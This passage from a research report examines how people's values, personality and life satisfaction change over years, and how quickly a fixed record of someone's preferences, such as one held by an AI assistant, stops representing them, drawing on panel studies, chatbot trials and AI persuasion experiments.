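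A problem like Ellenberg's also affects the favourite-things study. A person who gives each of her five favourites a 60% chance of staying the same over the decade will answer "the same" five times, even though she expects two of them to change. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and Quoidbach and colleagues reduced the answers to two categories for clarity. On the four-point scale, where people could express some doubt, the effect was about a third as large (a coefficient of −0.06 instead of −0.19) but still statistically significant.

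Measurement error is a third problem, and the 2013 paper doesn't correct for it. It inflates measured change more than predicted change, because someone who rates herself and forecasts her rating in the same sitting carries much the same mood and misreadings into both answers. If the American questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, its 0.52 would correspond to a true stability of

0.52 ÷ 0.80 = 0.65

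which is exactly what the French predictors forecast. In that case the mistake would lie with the reporters, who remembered more change than people really undergo.

### Students who forecast, waited and looked back

A better test measures predicted, actual and remembered change in the same people. Molouki and colleagues did this with 155 American college students over one year and with 203 graduating students over four months. At the start, the students rated their personalities and values and predicted their ratings at the second session. At that session, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. The graduating students also took a quiz of ten factual questions at both sessions.

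When the direction of change is ignored, the students predicted slightly less change (0.18 standard deviations) than they later remembered. This is a smaller version of the 2013 result. But predictions and memories were both well below the measured change, by 0.72 and 0.51 standard deviations respectively.

Noise could produce much of that shortfall. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires. When a separate group took each one twice within two weeks, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.795 for one questionnaire and 0.923 for the other. With a correlation of 0.795, two scores from a person who hasn't changed will differ by about half a standard deviation on average, compared with about 0.3 at 0.923. The more reliable questionnaire, also used in the 2013 study, was the only measure that didn't follow the general pattern. The quiz has the same weakness as the less reliable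 questionnaire. If a student knows half of all the answers, her score will change by nearly two questions on average from one set of ten to the next, just by luck.

This exception is what one would expect if the students had mainly failed to foresee the measurement error in their own answers. But it is only one result over four months, and Molouki and colleagues say the difference between their two questionnaires needs more study.

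Random errors cancel out in an average, so they can't explain what Molouki and colleagues found when they took the direction of change into account. The results below are for the less reliable questionnaire in the one-year study, in points on a 0-to-100 scale. The bottom row is the weighted average of the other two.

| Students | Number | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose scores fell overall | 78 | +3.6 | −12.3 |
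| Whose scores rose overall | 77 | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| All | 155 | +5.7 | +0.3 |

Molouki and colleagues conclude that people foresee their improvements fairly well and miss their declines. The first two rows make this pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. Some students were in the top row only because they had scored high by luck at the first session, which nobody could have predicted. If all 155 had expected to gain 5.7 points and their scores had then moved at random, those whose scores fell would still have seemed to miss their decline. The bottom row is more reliable evidence. The students expected to become better people by nearly six points, but on average they did not change. Across all the measures, predictions were too optimistic by 0.22 standard deviations, while memories had no consistent bias.

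It is less clear what this optimism means for preferences. Molouki and colleagues decided what counted as a decline by asking a separate group how they would feel if each trait or value rose or fell. People wanted more of every trait and of all ten values except conformity. By that standard, a student who comes to care less about achievement has declined, though he might see the change as an improvement. Ruth's change in preference from promotions to four-day weeks isn't obviously for better or worse, so optimism about herself wouldn't necessarily stop her from foreseeing it.

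### One survey, two conclusions about life satisfaction

The longest dispute over the illusion concerns life satisfaction, which isn't a preference, but researchers could compare people's forecasts with what later happened. In the Midlife in the United States survey, people rated their lives from 0 to 10 as they were now, ten years earlier and ten years in the future. Researchers ran the survey three times, about nine years apart.

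Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared how much each person had expected their life satisfaction to change with how much it did change. They used the 2,390 people who had answered every relevant question, whose average age at the second survey was 55. About 38% had forecast the change exactly, 36% had expected too little change and 26% too much, so Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion didn't describe the majority. Younger and middle-aged people had generally expected too much improvement, and older people too much decline.

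The survey also tests memory. At the second survey, people rated their lives ten years earlier at 7.45 on average, but at the time they had rated them at 7.91. Their current rating was 7.98, so they remembered an improvement of about half a point when their ratings had barely changed. This is evidence against treating remembered change as a record of real change, at least for happiness.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and found the illusion after all. They compared how much each person's life satisfaction changed, up or down, with how much that person had predicted it would change. On average, the predictions were too small by 0.15 points. They explain that a population's average can stay nearly constant while individuals change, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper hardly varies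 although every lift is moving.

A made-up example shows how both sides could be right about the same numbers. Ruth, Paul and Nadia each rate their lives, forecast a rating, and rate their lives again ten years later.

| | Now | Forecast | Ten years later | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 7 | 8 | +1 | +2 |
| Paul | 7 | 8 | 4 | +1 | −3 |
| Nadia | 5 | 6 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
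| Average, with direction | | | | +1 | 0 |
| Average size, without direction | | | | 1 | 2 |

The three expected an improvement that didn't come, so they predicted too much change when its direction is counted. If direction is ignored, they predicted half as much change as they went through.

In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) showed that this had happened. In their sample, the average size of the change was 0.97 points and the average predicted size was 0.82, as the illusion implies. But once they counted direction, people had expected 0.26 points more improvement than they got.

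The size of a change matters more than its direction for a fixed target, because a preference that moves either way can make the target wrong. This favours the measure Quoidbach and colleagues chose. But noise inflates that measure, and neither side corrected for the noise in single-question ratings.

The correlations that Harris and Busseri publish make a rough correction possible. People's ratings correlated at 0.46 from the first survey to the second, 0.52 from the second to the third and 0.45 from the first to the third. By Heise's method, which served earlier for the medical students' personalities, the reliability is

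0.46 × 0.52 ÷ 0.45 = 0.53

so nearly half of the differences between people's ratings at any one time had gone by the next survey, nine years later. Some of that may be real, such as the effect of a bad year at work, but hardly anybody could have named the year in advance.

The same table of correlations shows that people's ratings of their present satisfaction predicted their later satisfaction better than their own forecasts did, which matters more for Ruth's assistant than the dispute does. Ratings at the second survey correlated at 0.52 with ratings nine years later, while forecasts correlated with those later ratings at only 0.36. Using both hardly helps, since the best combination of the two would correlate with the later rating at about 0.523. People expected their lives to change, but their expectations contained almost no information about whose lives would change or in which direction.

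### Japan, the United States and politics

Nearly all the early research studied Europeans and North Americans. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared 3,987 Americans with 1,027 Japanese on life satisfaction, and then 815 Americans with 794 Japanese on personality. For each person, Haas and Omura subtracted the size of the predicted change from the size of the remembered change, regardless of direction.

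| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (scale of 0 to 10) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Personality (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Both countries showed a gap, and it was two to three times as large in the United States. The countries also differed on family and work, but not on money or health.

Quoidbach and colleagues suggested in 2013 that people don't like to imagine changing because they think well of themselves, and that they assume a change is unlikely because it is hard to imagine. Jarrett found the first explanation hard to reconcile with how many people doubt themselves, but Haas and Omura's results give it some support. Americans had higher self-esteem and were surer that they knew themselves, which statistically accounted for part of the difference between the countries.

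But neither of their studies measured how much people actually changed, a limitation that Young (2021) also notes in *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change in the future*. A person who exaggerates her past improvement gets a high score on this measure even if her forecast is perfect. The American answers about life satisfaction came from the second wave of the midlife survey, when people remembered half a point of improvement that hadn't happened, so some of the American excess probably comes from bad memory. On average, Americans rated their past personalities as worse than their present ones, while Japanese participants rated the two about the same.

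Van Ryzin (2016) reported evidence of the illusion in the work motivations of public employees, though Quoidbach and colleagues list his study among those that relied on recollection or on reports by others. Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, argue that people who don't expect their political attitudes to change contribute to polarisation. Panel studies of political opinion offer some support for this suggestion, as most people in them who expected to keep their views would have been right, at least over four years.

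### How large the illusion is without the noise

People seem to expect less change than they remember, a finding replicated in France, the United States and Japan. The gap for personality is fairly small, about 0.28 standard deviations in the French sample. Whether people also expect less change than they will undergo depends on how much of the measured change is measurement error. The table divides the measured stabilities by several possible reliabilities, treating the coefficients as if they were ordinary correlations. The life satisfaction figures come from Quoidbach and colleagues (2020).

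| Reliability | Personality over ten years (forecast 0.65) | Life satisfaction over about nine years (forecast 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

If the questionnaires measured perfectly, people underestimated their change by a fair amount. If their reliability was 0.9, people still underestimated it, but only modestly. For personality, the forecasts would then imply that about 73 in 100 pairs of people keep their order on a trait, while the true figure would be about 70. At a reliability of 0.8, the illusion disappears for personality and almost disappears for life satisfaction, and at 0.7, people expected more change than they went through. Questionnaires this short often have reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, and Heise's method gives an even lower reliability for the life satisfaction question.

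The forecasts also contain some random error, which makes people seem to have expected more change than they did. Correcting for this error would restore part of the illusion. People may still slightly underestimate how much their personality will change, but the studies don't establish a large underestimate.

Values are the harder case, and they are closer to what an AI target records. The gap between remembered and predicted change was by far the largest for values, at nearly a full standard deviation, and the studies that measured real change in values ran for a year or less, with one brief rating per value. People may badly underestimate how much their values will shift over a decade. They may also misremember what they cared about ten years earlier, which is easy to do without a written record.

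Either way, Ruth is a poor source for the dates on her list. She might be roughly right about how much she will change overall, but the life satisfaction data suggest that she couldn't predict which entries she will drop. Her assistant would do better to base the dates on how other people who were thirty-one ten years ago have changed since, and to ask her what she wants now instead of what she will want later.

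## What speeds change up: life events and AI use

Ruth's assistant could use rates from other people to set sensible review dates for the average thirty-one-year-old, but some people may change much faster than average. The Dutch panel's corrected stability of 0.83 over eleven years could mean that everyone's values changed at about the same rate, or that four-fifths of the panel had a stability of 0.93 and the other fifth had 0.43. In the second case, dates based on the average would be too early for most people and far too late for the rest. The assistant could set better dates if it could tell who was likely to change fast, and a major life event is the obvious sign to look for.

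### New jobs, new countries and new children

People choose many of the events that seem to change them. If Ruth joined the police and then rated security higher than her old colleagues do, the training might have changed her, or she might have applied because she already cared about security. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, separated these explanations by following people through three transitions. People whose values fit the new setting at the start selected themselves into it, but if their values moved towards it later, the setting probably changed them.

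In one of the three studies, police trainees in England rated their values before training and again nine months later. Smallenbroek and colleagues read the result as evidence of self-selection, in which people who already hold certain values strongly develop them further. If people choose a career because of values they already hold, an old target might become more accurate over time.

Migrants' values adapted more to their new setting. Bardi and colleagues found that values adapted more when a transition changed more aspects of life, and migration changed the most. The number of things an event changes may therefore be a better guide than the kind of event, although three transitions made by different sorts of people are limited evidence. Ruth's assistant would have more reason to ask again after she moved abroad than after she took a new job in the same city.

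The evidence on parenthood is thin, and much of it concerns environmental attitudes. *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* describes earlier findings as mixed and mostly based on surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show whether having a child changed anyone's attitudes.

In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Vecchione (2022) writes that researchers have also reported changed values after a diagnosis of serious illness, a war, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a military mission in Afghanistan. But according to Leijen and colleagues, studies of life events typically measure values only twice. Two measurements can show that values changed, but not whether they later changed back, as wishes about medical treatment did after a hospital stay.

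### Values during the pandemic

COVID-19 is a useful test because hardly anybody chose it, which mostly removes the problem of self-selection. Researchers in two countries had also measured people's values before the pandemic began and could measure them more than once afterwards. The table shows average changes, as Vecchione summarises them.

| Panel | When people answered | Changes still present at the last survey | Changes that had faded |
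|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2017 to December 2020 | conservation up, though slightly below its peak; self-transcendence down | openness to change fell, then recovered |
| Poland | June 2019, two weeks into the first lockdown, and two weeks after that | respect for rules, humility, tolerance, care for nature and independence of thought up; hedonism down | security and care for other people rose, then mostly fell back |

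In Poland, the rise in the importance people placed on security mostly disappeared within two weeks. That is too fast for a change in what people want from life, and looks more like alarm at the news. An assistant set up in the first two weeks of lockdown would have recorded that alarm as a priority. Some changes were still present when the researchers stopped measuring, after about a month in Poland and eight months in Australia. The Australian changes were larger among people who worried more about the virus.

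Vecchione's own study followed 187 Italians from July 2020, when infections were low, to November, when the second wave was at its worst. None of the four groups of values changed on average, but individuals differed in how much they changed. About a quarter of the participants said their household finances had become more difficult since before the pandemic, and conservation values rose more among them than among the others.

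Losing income may have made these people care more about security and order. However, they described their finances only in November, in the same survey that measured their values for the second time, and people who have become more anxious about security may also judge their finances more harshly. People whose conservation values rose also reported more behaviour that expresses those values, such as taking special steps to avoid illness. This suggests that careless answers don't fully explain the change, though they reported the behaviour in the same survey.

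The last survey of the Dutch panel took place in the first year of the pandemic, yet the average retest correlation was no lower from 2017 to 2020 than over the previous three years. The correlation for security, the value one would expect the pandemic to affect most, fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. There is no sign that many people changed rank relative to others, though these correlations would not detect a shift that everyone shared.

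These results fit earlier research on adults. According to *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), that research found that most changes in values are temporary or follow major changes in people's surroundings. After a shock, the assistant should therefore ask Ruth again, but wait some months before replacing her old answers with the new ones.

### Young people whose values fit together poorly

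Daniel and colleagues looked for a warning sign of value change that would be visible before any life event. They combined 13 samples from seven cultures, totaling 7,126 children and adolescents. The average age in each sample at the start ranged from 6 to 15. Participants had rated their values two to six times, three months to two years apart.

The researchers scored how well each child's values fitted together at the first survey. Their method arranges the ten values on a flat map, much like Schwartz's circle, and places each child near the values she rates highly and far from those she doesn't. Independence and obedience lie on opposite sides, so a child who rates both very highly can't be close to both, and she fits the map poorly. Her incoherence score was the size of this misfit.

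Children with less coherent values changed more later. The average correlations between incoherence and change ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how the researchers measured each. If scores follow a bell curve, the child with less coherent values also changed more in 55 to 63 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. The link appeared in nearly all the samples and varied little with age.

Daniel and colleagues suggest that people find conflicting goals uncomfortable or hard to pursue together, and that they change their values to resolve the conflict. Careless answers probably also explain part of the result. A child who answers carelessly will give ratings that don't fit the map, and her next careless ratings will differ from them even if her values haven't changed. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.40 when the researchers measured change as the difference between two surveys, and 0.15 to 0.29 when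 they measured it as a trend over three or more. Noise would produce that pattern, because a trend based on more answers is less noisy, but the two sets of figures also come from partly different samples.

Even if the cause is partly noise, the score would be useful to an assistant, since an old target based on careless answers is poor anyway. The score is also available on the first day. But it is a weak predictor, and the participants were all young. It would not have flagged Ruth's list, which put security high and independence low, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

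### Four weeks with a chatbot

AI systems might speed up change by persuading people or by becoming part of their daily lives. The second is harder to study because people choose how much to use a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by assigning people to chatbots at random.

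The researchers began with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, more humorous and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They created five versions this way. A total of 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, or roughly two or three hours in total. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed their personal lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

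The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions with those who had the relationship-avoiding ones. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | 11.0 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
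| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | 0.2 |

The fourth row is the clearest case of chatbots changing a preference, in this case how much people wanted chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues asked the same question before the trial and adjusted for the answers. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised this preference by a further 7.5 points. A target fixed before the trial would have missed the change. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, that could mean either that the target was out of date or that it protected people from an influence they didn't ask for.

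In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later it had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. Change might require repeated use, but the studies also differed in timing. The daily users answered on their last day of use, while these people answered after a month without the chatbot. The effect of daily use might also have faded after a month's break.

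After one conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. A preference recorded on the first day would have been much too strong four weeks later, even if nothing else in the person's life had changed. Differences in emotional and social health were close to zero.

The trial compared styles of AI, so it can't show the effect of using a chatbot at all. It measured attitudes towards AI, feelings and health, but not the basic values that a person's choices about work or family depend on.

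### How much persuasion is left after ten months

Persuasion experiments measure opinions on topics other than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far, from four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

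The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

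The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The first version of the paper appeared in June 2026. In September, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments, about two-thirds, rated the same proposals. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations, with a median of ten.

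| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at the follow-up (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Its effect on behaviour also faded. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than those who had talked about something unrelated. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers it competed with had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

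The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but they waited longer than the one and two months of the earlier follow-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. If the effect on opinions shrank at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months and would eventually disappear. But there were only two measurements, so the effect could just as well have dropped quickly and then stayed at 1.9 points permanently. The difference matters for people who talk to an AI every day. If every conversation on a topic left 1.9 permanent points and these added up, seven conversations would leave as large an effect as one conversation has on the day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

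An assistant that records opinions needs to account for when it records them. If a chatbot has just spent 15 minutes persuading Ruth, her opinion on that subject is unusually unreliable, and her answer from the week before probably predicts next year's answer better.

### Whether the older rates still hold

Most of the rates of change in values, traits and political opinions come from years when hardly anyone used an AI assistant. The Dutch figures end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the American panels on moral and political attitudes end in 2014. The newer experiments neither overturn nor confirm these rates, because they measured attitudes towards AI over four weeks, or one policy opinion for up to ten months. They can't show whether a decade of AI use changes how much someone cares about security or independence.

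Such a change is possible. Daniel and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberate interventions changed people's values, though they add that such changes may be short-lived. AI use could also add to any change that recommendation systems already produce. People already use AI for more than practical tasks. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used it for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the year before the trial, and 4% did so daily.

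AI could also slow change down. Lake and colleagues suggested in their study of Australian adults that acting on a value strengthens it. If an assistant fills Ruth's evenings with work calls because she once put achievement first, she acts on that value every day and has few chances to find out how much she values a free evening. If many people used AI this way, their values would look more stable than they used to, and a fixed target would seem accurate partly because it had helped keep those values from changing.

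To find out, researchers would need a panel that records both values and AI use over several years. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't be enough. Kirk and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to use AI for companionship, and young adults' values change faster anyway, so users would seem to change faster even if AI had no effect. A useful panel would therefore need to measure:

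- values, several times before a person starts using AI heavily and several times afterwards, with some repeats within weeks to estimate the noise;
- how much people use AI and what for, preferably from usage records instead of memory;
- moves, births, illnesses and job changes, since these may alter both a person's values and her use of AI.

*Does having children increase environmental concern?* (Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, 2020) used seven waves of the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study to compare trends in people's attitudes before and after the birth of a child. The same method could compare trends before and after people start using AI regularly. Some doubt about cause would remain, because people may start using AI when they are changing for other reasons. Randomly offering some study participants a free AI assistant would remove most of that doubt, provided enough of the others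 went without one.

The panel would also have to be large or run for many years. If the losses compound, the Dutch figure of 0.83 over eleven years means a loss of about 1.7% a year. If heavy AI use doubled that loss, the retest correlation for a single value after three years would be about 0.49 among heavy users and 0.51 among everyone else. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard would take more than 6,000 people in each group. After eleven years, the correlations would be about 0.37 and 0.45, and about 900 people in each group would be enough. Improving the measurement would be quicker than waiting. If averaging repeated answers raised the reliability from the Dutch panel's 0.54 to 0.8, about 1,100 people in each group would be enough after three years.

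None of the value studies described so far relates change in values to AI use, and it is unclear whether any panel now running records both. The Dutch and New Zealand panels would have an advantage in studying the link because they include answers from before AI assistants became common, which can no longer be collected.

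## How long a fixed target remains a fair proxy

To set a review date, Ruth's assistant needs to know how much worse its choices get as her list ages. The studies mostly report correlations, which don't measure this directly, but some arithmetic can convert them into estimates of the loss and the years it takes. Calculations without a named source were done for this report.

### What a correlation costs

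The initial-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues define adds up scores over many steps. The simplest case is a single choice. Let x be an option's value to Ruth when she set up the assistant and y its value to her now, both in standard deviations above or below the average option. Suppose x and y are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that y rises with x along a straight line, with some scatter. If their correlation is r, an option with an old value of x has an expected present value of

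E(y | x) = r × x

Let m be the expected height of the best of n options above the average one. An assistant with Ruth's current values gains m by choosing the best. An assistant with her old values picks the option with the highest x, which is also m above average on the old scale, and expects to gain only r × m on the new one. So

share of the gain kept = (r × m) ÷ m = r

Suppose an AI chooses among ten options using a person's old ratings, which have a correlation of 0.7 with the person's current ratings. If the ratings are normally distributed, the AI's choice will be, on average, 1.08 standard deviations better than a random one by the person's current ratings. With up-to-date ratings, it would be 1.54 standard deviations better.

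A second measure is the chance that the old and new values put two randomly chosen options in the same order:

chance of agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The last column of the table extends this to three options and gives the chance that the old favourite is still the favourite.

| r | Share of the gain kept | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
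| 0.9 | 90% | 86% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 75% | 64% |
| 0.61 | 61% | 71% | 59% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 33% |

At r = 0.9, the old list misorders 14% of pairs but loses only 10% of the gain, because most of its errors are on near-ties. It still correctly orders 93% of pairs that were once one standard deviation apart, but only 77% of those that were half a standard deviation apart. The assistant should therefore put little trust in a slight preference Ruth once had for one flat over another, but it can rely on a strong preference for longer.

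The calculations below use 0.9 and 0.8 as the limits for a fair proxy. Both limits are arbitrary. Someone who would accept losing a tenth of the gain when choosing a film might not accept it when choosing a job.

### Adding the noise in the first measurement

The formula assumes that the assistant knew exactly what Ruth wanted on the first day. In practice it had her answers, which contain error. Scores with a reliability of R correlate with the true values at √R, so

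share of the gain kept = √R × corrected stability

A retest correlation is lower than this because both tests contain noise, so it equals the corrected stability multiplied by R. Here only the first measurement contains noise, because the success of the assistant's choice depends on whether it matches what Ruth really wants now, regardless of how she would fill in a form today.

The table assumes the same amount of change in every row, the change in Dutch values over twelve years (a corrected stability of 0.83), and varies the reliability of the starting measurement. Two of the reliabilities come from the risk measures that Bagaïni and colleagues analysed, so those rows assume that attitudes to risk change as slowly as values.

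| Starting measurement | Reliability | Share on the first day | Share after twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in a risk task | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| One Dutch values questionnaire | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| A stated attitude to risk | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Four Dutch values questionnaires, averaged | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A perfect measurement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

In the first three rows, poor measurement reduces the gain more than the twelve years of change do. A target based on a single values questionnaire loses 27% of the gain before Ruth has changed at all, and another 12 or 13 percentage points over the next twelve years. A target based on a perfect measurement would lose 17% over the same period. A target based on any questionnaire with a reliability below about 0.69 loses more than 17% on the day she fills it in.

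Even an imperfect old record can be better than a new one. The average of four questionnaires from twelve years ago keeps 75% of the gain, compared with 73% for a single questionnaire from this morning. This assumes that the errors in the four are independent, so Ruth would need to have answered them weeks or months apart.

The reliability of 0.53 also counts everything that came and went within a year as noise. On the other reading of the Dutch data, reliability is 0.69 and corrected stability is 0.64. The share after twelve years is then 0.83 × 0.64, or 0.53, compared with 0.60 in the table. The two readings give very different estimates of how much people changed, but much closer estimates of how well a single old questionnaire would represent them.

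### Solving for time

If people keep a constant share k of their stability each year, then r = kᵗ after t years. The Dutch figure of 0.83 over eleven years gives

k = 0.83^(1/11) = 0.983

and the time until r falls to a chosen limit is

t = ln(limit) ÷ ln(k)

This comes to about 6 years for a limit of 0.9 and about 13 for 0.8. Both times assume that the first measurement captured people's values perfectly. A target based on one Dutch questionnaire starts at 0.73, already below both limits. A target based on four questionnaires starts just above 0.9, drops below it within months, and stays above 0.8 for about 7 years.

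A single retest can't check the assumption that the rate is constant. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, illustrate this with adults' retest correlations for the Big Five traits, which average about 0.65. They draw two curves through the same correlations. One falls toward zero and the other levels off at about 0.55, so they imply very different accuracy for a target fixed forty years ago.

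For a decline that levels off, leaving out measurement error, the correlation after t years is

r = 1 − change × (1 − stabchᵗ)

where change is the share of the differences between people that can change, and stabch is how much of that part survives each year. Solving for time gives

t = ln(1 − (1 − limit) ÷ change) ÷ ln(stabch)

If change is smaller than 1 − limit, there is no solution, because r never falls that far.

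Schimmack (2019), in *Open SOEP*, estimated change and stabch for personality in the German panel, with averages of 0.31 and 0.74 across the five traits. With those figures, r falls to 0.9 after 1.3 years and to 0.8 after 3.4, then settles at 0.69. For conscientiousness, r falls to 0.9 in less than a year and to 0.8 in about two, while for extraversion it takes nearly two years to reach 0.9 and between five and six to reach 0.8. With the older estimates by Anusic and Schimmack, in which change is 0.17, r falls to 0.9 after about nine months but never falls to 0.8.

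Results from American adults who took a personality test three times, about ten years apart, seem to contradict this. At their rate of 0.9935 a year, r stays above 0.9 for about 16 years and above 0.8 for about 34. Part of the gap comes from how the two analyses classify temporary changes. With tests ten years apart, a constant-rate model treats anything that fades within a few years as noise. The German analysis, with tests four years apart and an extra wave, counts some of it as real change. If Ruth's interests shifted for a year or two and then shifted back, the German method would count her target as wrong in the meantime, while the American method would treat the shift as noise in her answers.

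*The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (Replication Index, 2019), the source of the American figures, cautions that three tests aren't enough to check the model, since reliability may rise over time or part of personality may never change. Estimates of the constant rate also differ. *Personality Over Time* (Replication Index, 2021) gives 0.96 a year, based on early studies with small samples, and warns that the rate may not be constant. At 0.96, r would fall to 0.9 in under three years.

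### A levelling-off decline for the Dutch values

The same formula works for the Dutch values, but the ratio of the twelve-year correlation to the one-year correlation fixes only one of the two unknowns, so the other has to come from elsewhere. The table shows results for the German survival rate of 0.74 and for a rate of 0.90, which means slower change. Its last column gives the raw correlation that each rate predicts for questionnaires three years apart.

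| Model | Years to 0.9 | Years to 0.8 | Where r settles | Predicted three-year correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6 | 13 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Levelling off, survival of 0.90 a year | 4 | 13 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Levelling off, survival of 0.74 a year | 2 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Leijen and colleagues could measure the three-year correlation twice, and it was 0.525 both times. That is closer to the first two rows than to the third, so Dutch values probably don't change in the quick, partly reversible way that German personality scores seem to. The test is weak because the panel was ageing, and older people's values are mostly steadier, which would keep the later correlations up under any of the models.

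In both of the better-fitting models, r falls to 0.8 after about 13 years, though it reaches 0.9 after four years in one and six in the other. The models diverge more after 13 years, and at fifty years r is 0.42 with the constant rate and 0.73 with the slower levelling-off version. The Dutch panel has not run nearly long enough to show which model is more accurate.

Age makes a bigger difference than the choice between those two models, at least in the first decade. The Dutch Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, had an adjusted stability of 0.64. At a constant rate of change, their r is multiplied by 0.96 each year, so it falls to 0.9 after two to three years and to 0.8 after five to six. The baby boomers, who were 54 on average, take about 9 years to reach 0.9 and 18 to reach 0.8. These figures assume that both generations' answers are equally noisy. If the Millennials answer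 more carelessly, their values change more slowly than estimated here.

### The cases side by side

The times in this table assume a constant rate unless the row mentions another model. They describe the underlying preference, before any loss from a noisy first measurement. A blank means the published data can't support a figure.

| Preference and people | Interval | Observed stability | Corrected stability | Years to 0.9 | Years to 0.8 |
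|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic values, all Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 | 0.83 | 6 | 13 |
| Basic values, Dutch people aged about 21 | 12 years | 0.34 | 0.64 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
| Basic values, Dutch people aged about 54 | 12 years | 0.47 | 0.87 | 9 | 18 |
| Personality, American adults | 20 years | 0.77 | 0.88 | 16 | 34 |
| Personality, German adults, levelling off | 12 years | | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Personality, medical students | 6 years | 0.56 | 0.68 | 2 | 3–4 |
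| Personality, American high-school students | 50 years | 0.23 | 0.31 | 2–5 | 4–10 |
| Patience, low-income Americans | 2 years | 0.40 | about 0.6 | under 2 | under 2 |
| Stated attitude to risk | 6 months | 0.68 | | | |
| Moral and political attitudes | 4 years | | | | |
| Accepting or refusing life-prolonging treatment | 6 years | 76–86% same answer | | | |
| Music and podcasts, unchanged recommendation model | 3 years | 69% of first score | | under 1 | 1–3 |

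Some estimates in the table are less certain than others. The range for the high-school students depends on whether they changed evenly over fifty years or mostly before age thirty. Other studies suggest the latter is more likely. The patience figure uses a reliability estimate from different samples. The 34-year figure for American adults extrapolates well beyond the twenty years measured.

The blanks have different causes. Bagaïni and colleagues modelled how attitudes to risk change, but published the relevant parameters only in charts. For political attitudes, the American researchers reported how much weight the latest answer deserves, which can't be converted into a correlation. For treatment wishes, one could convert the percentage of matching answers into a correlation, but without a second questionnaire a few weeks after the first, nobody can separate noise from change.

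Young people change faster than older adults in studies of both values and traits. A target fixed in someone's early twenties loses a tenth of the gain within about two or three years in both the Dutch and the medical-student data. The same loss usually takes longer for older adults, but how much longer depends heavily on the measure and the model.

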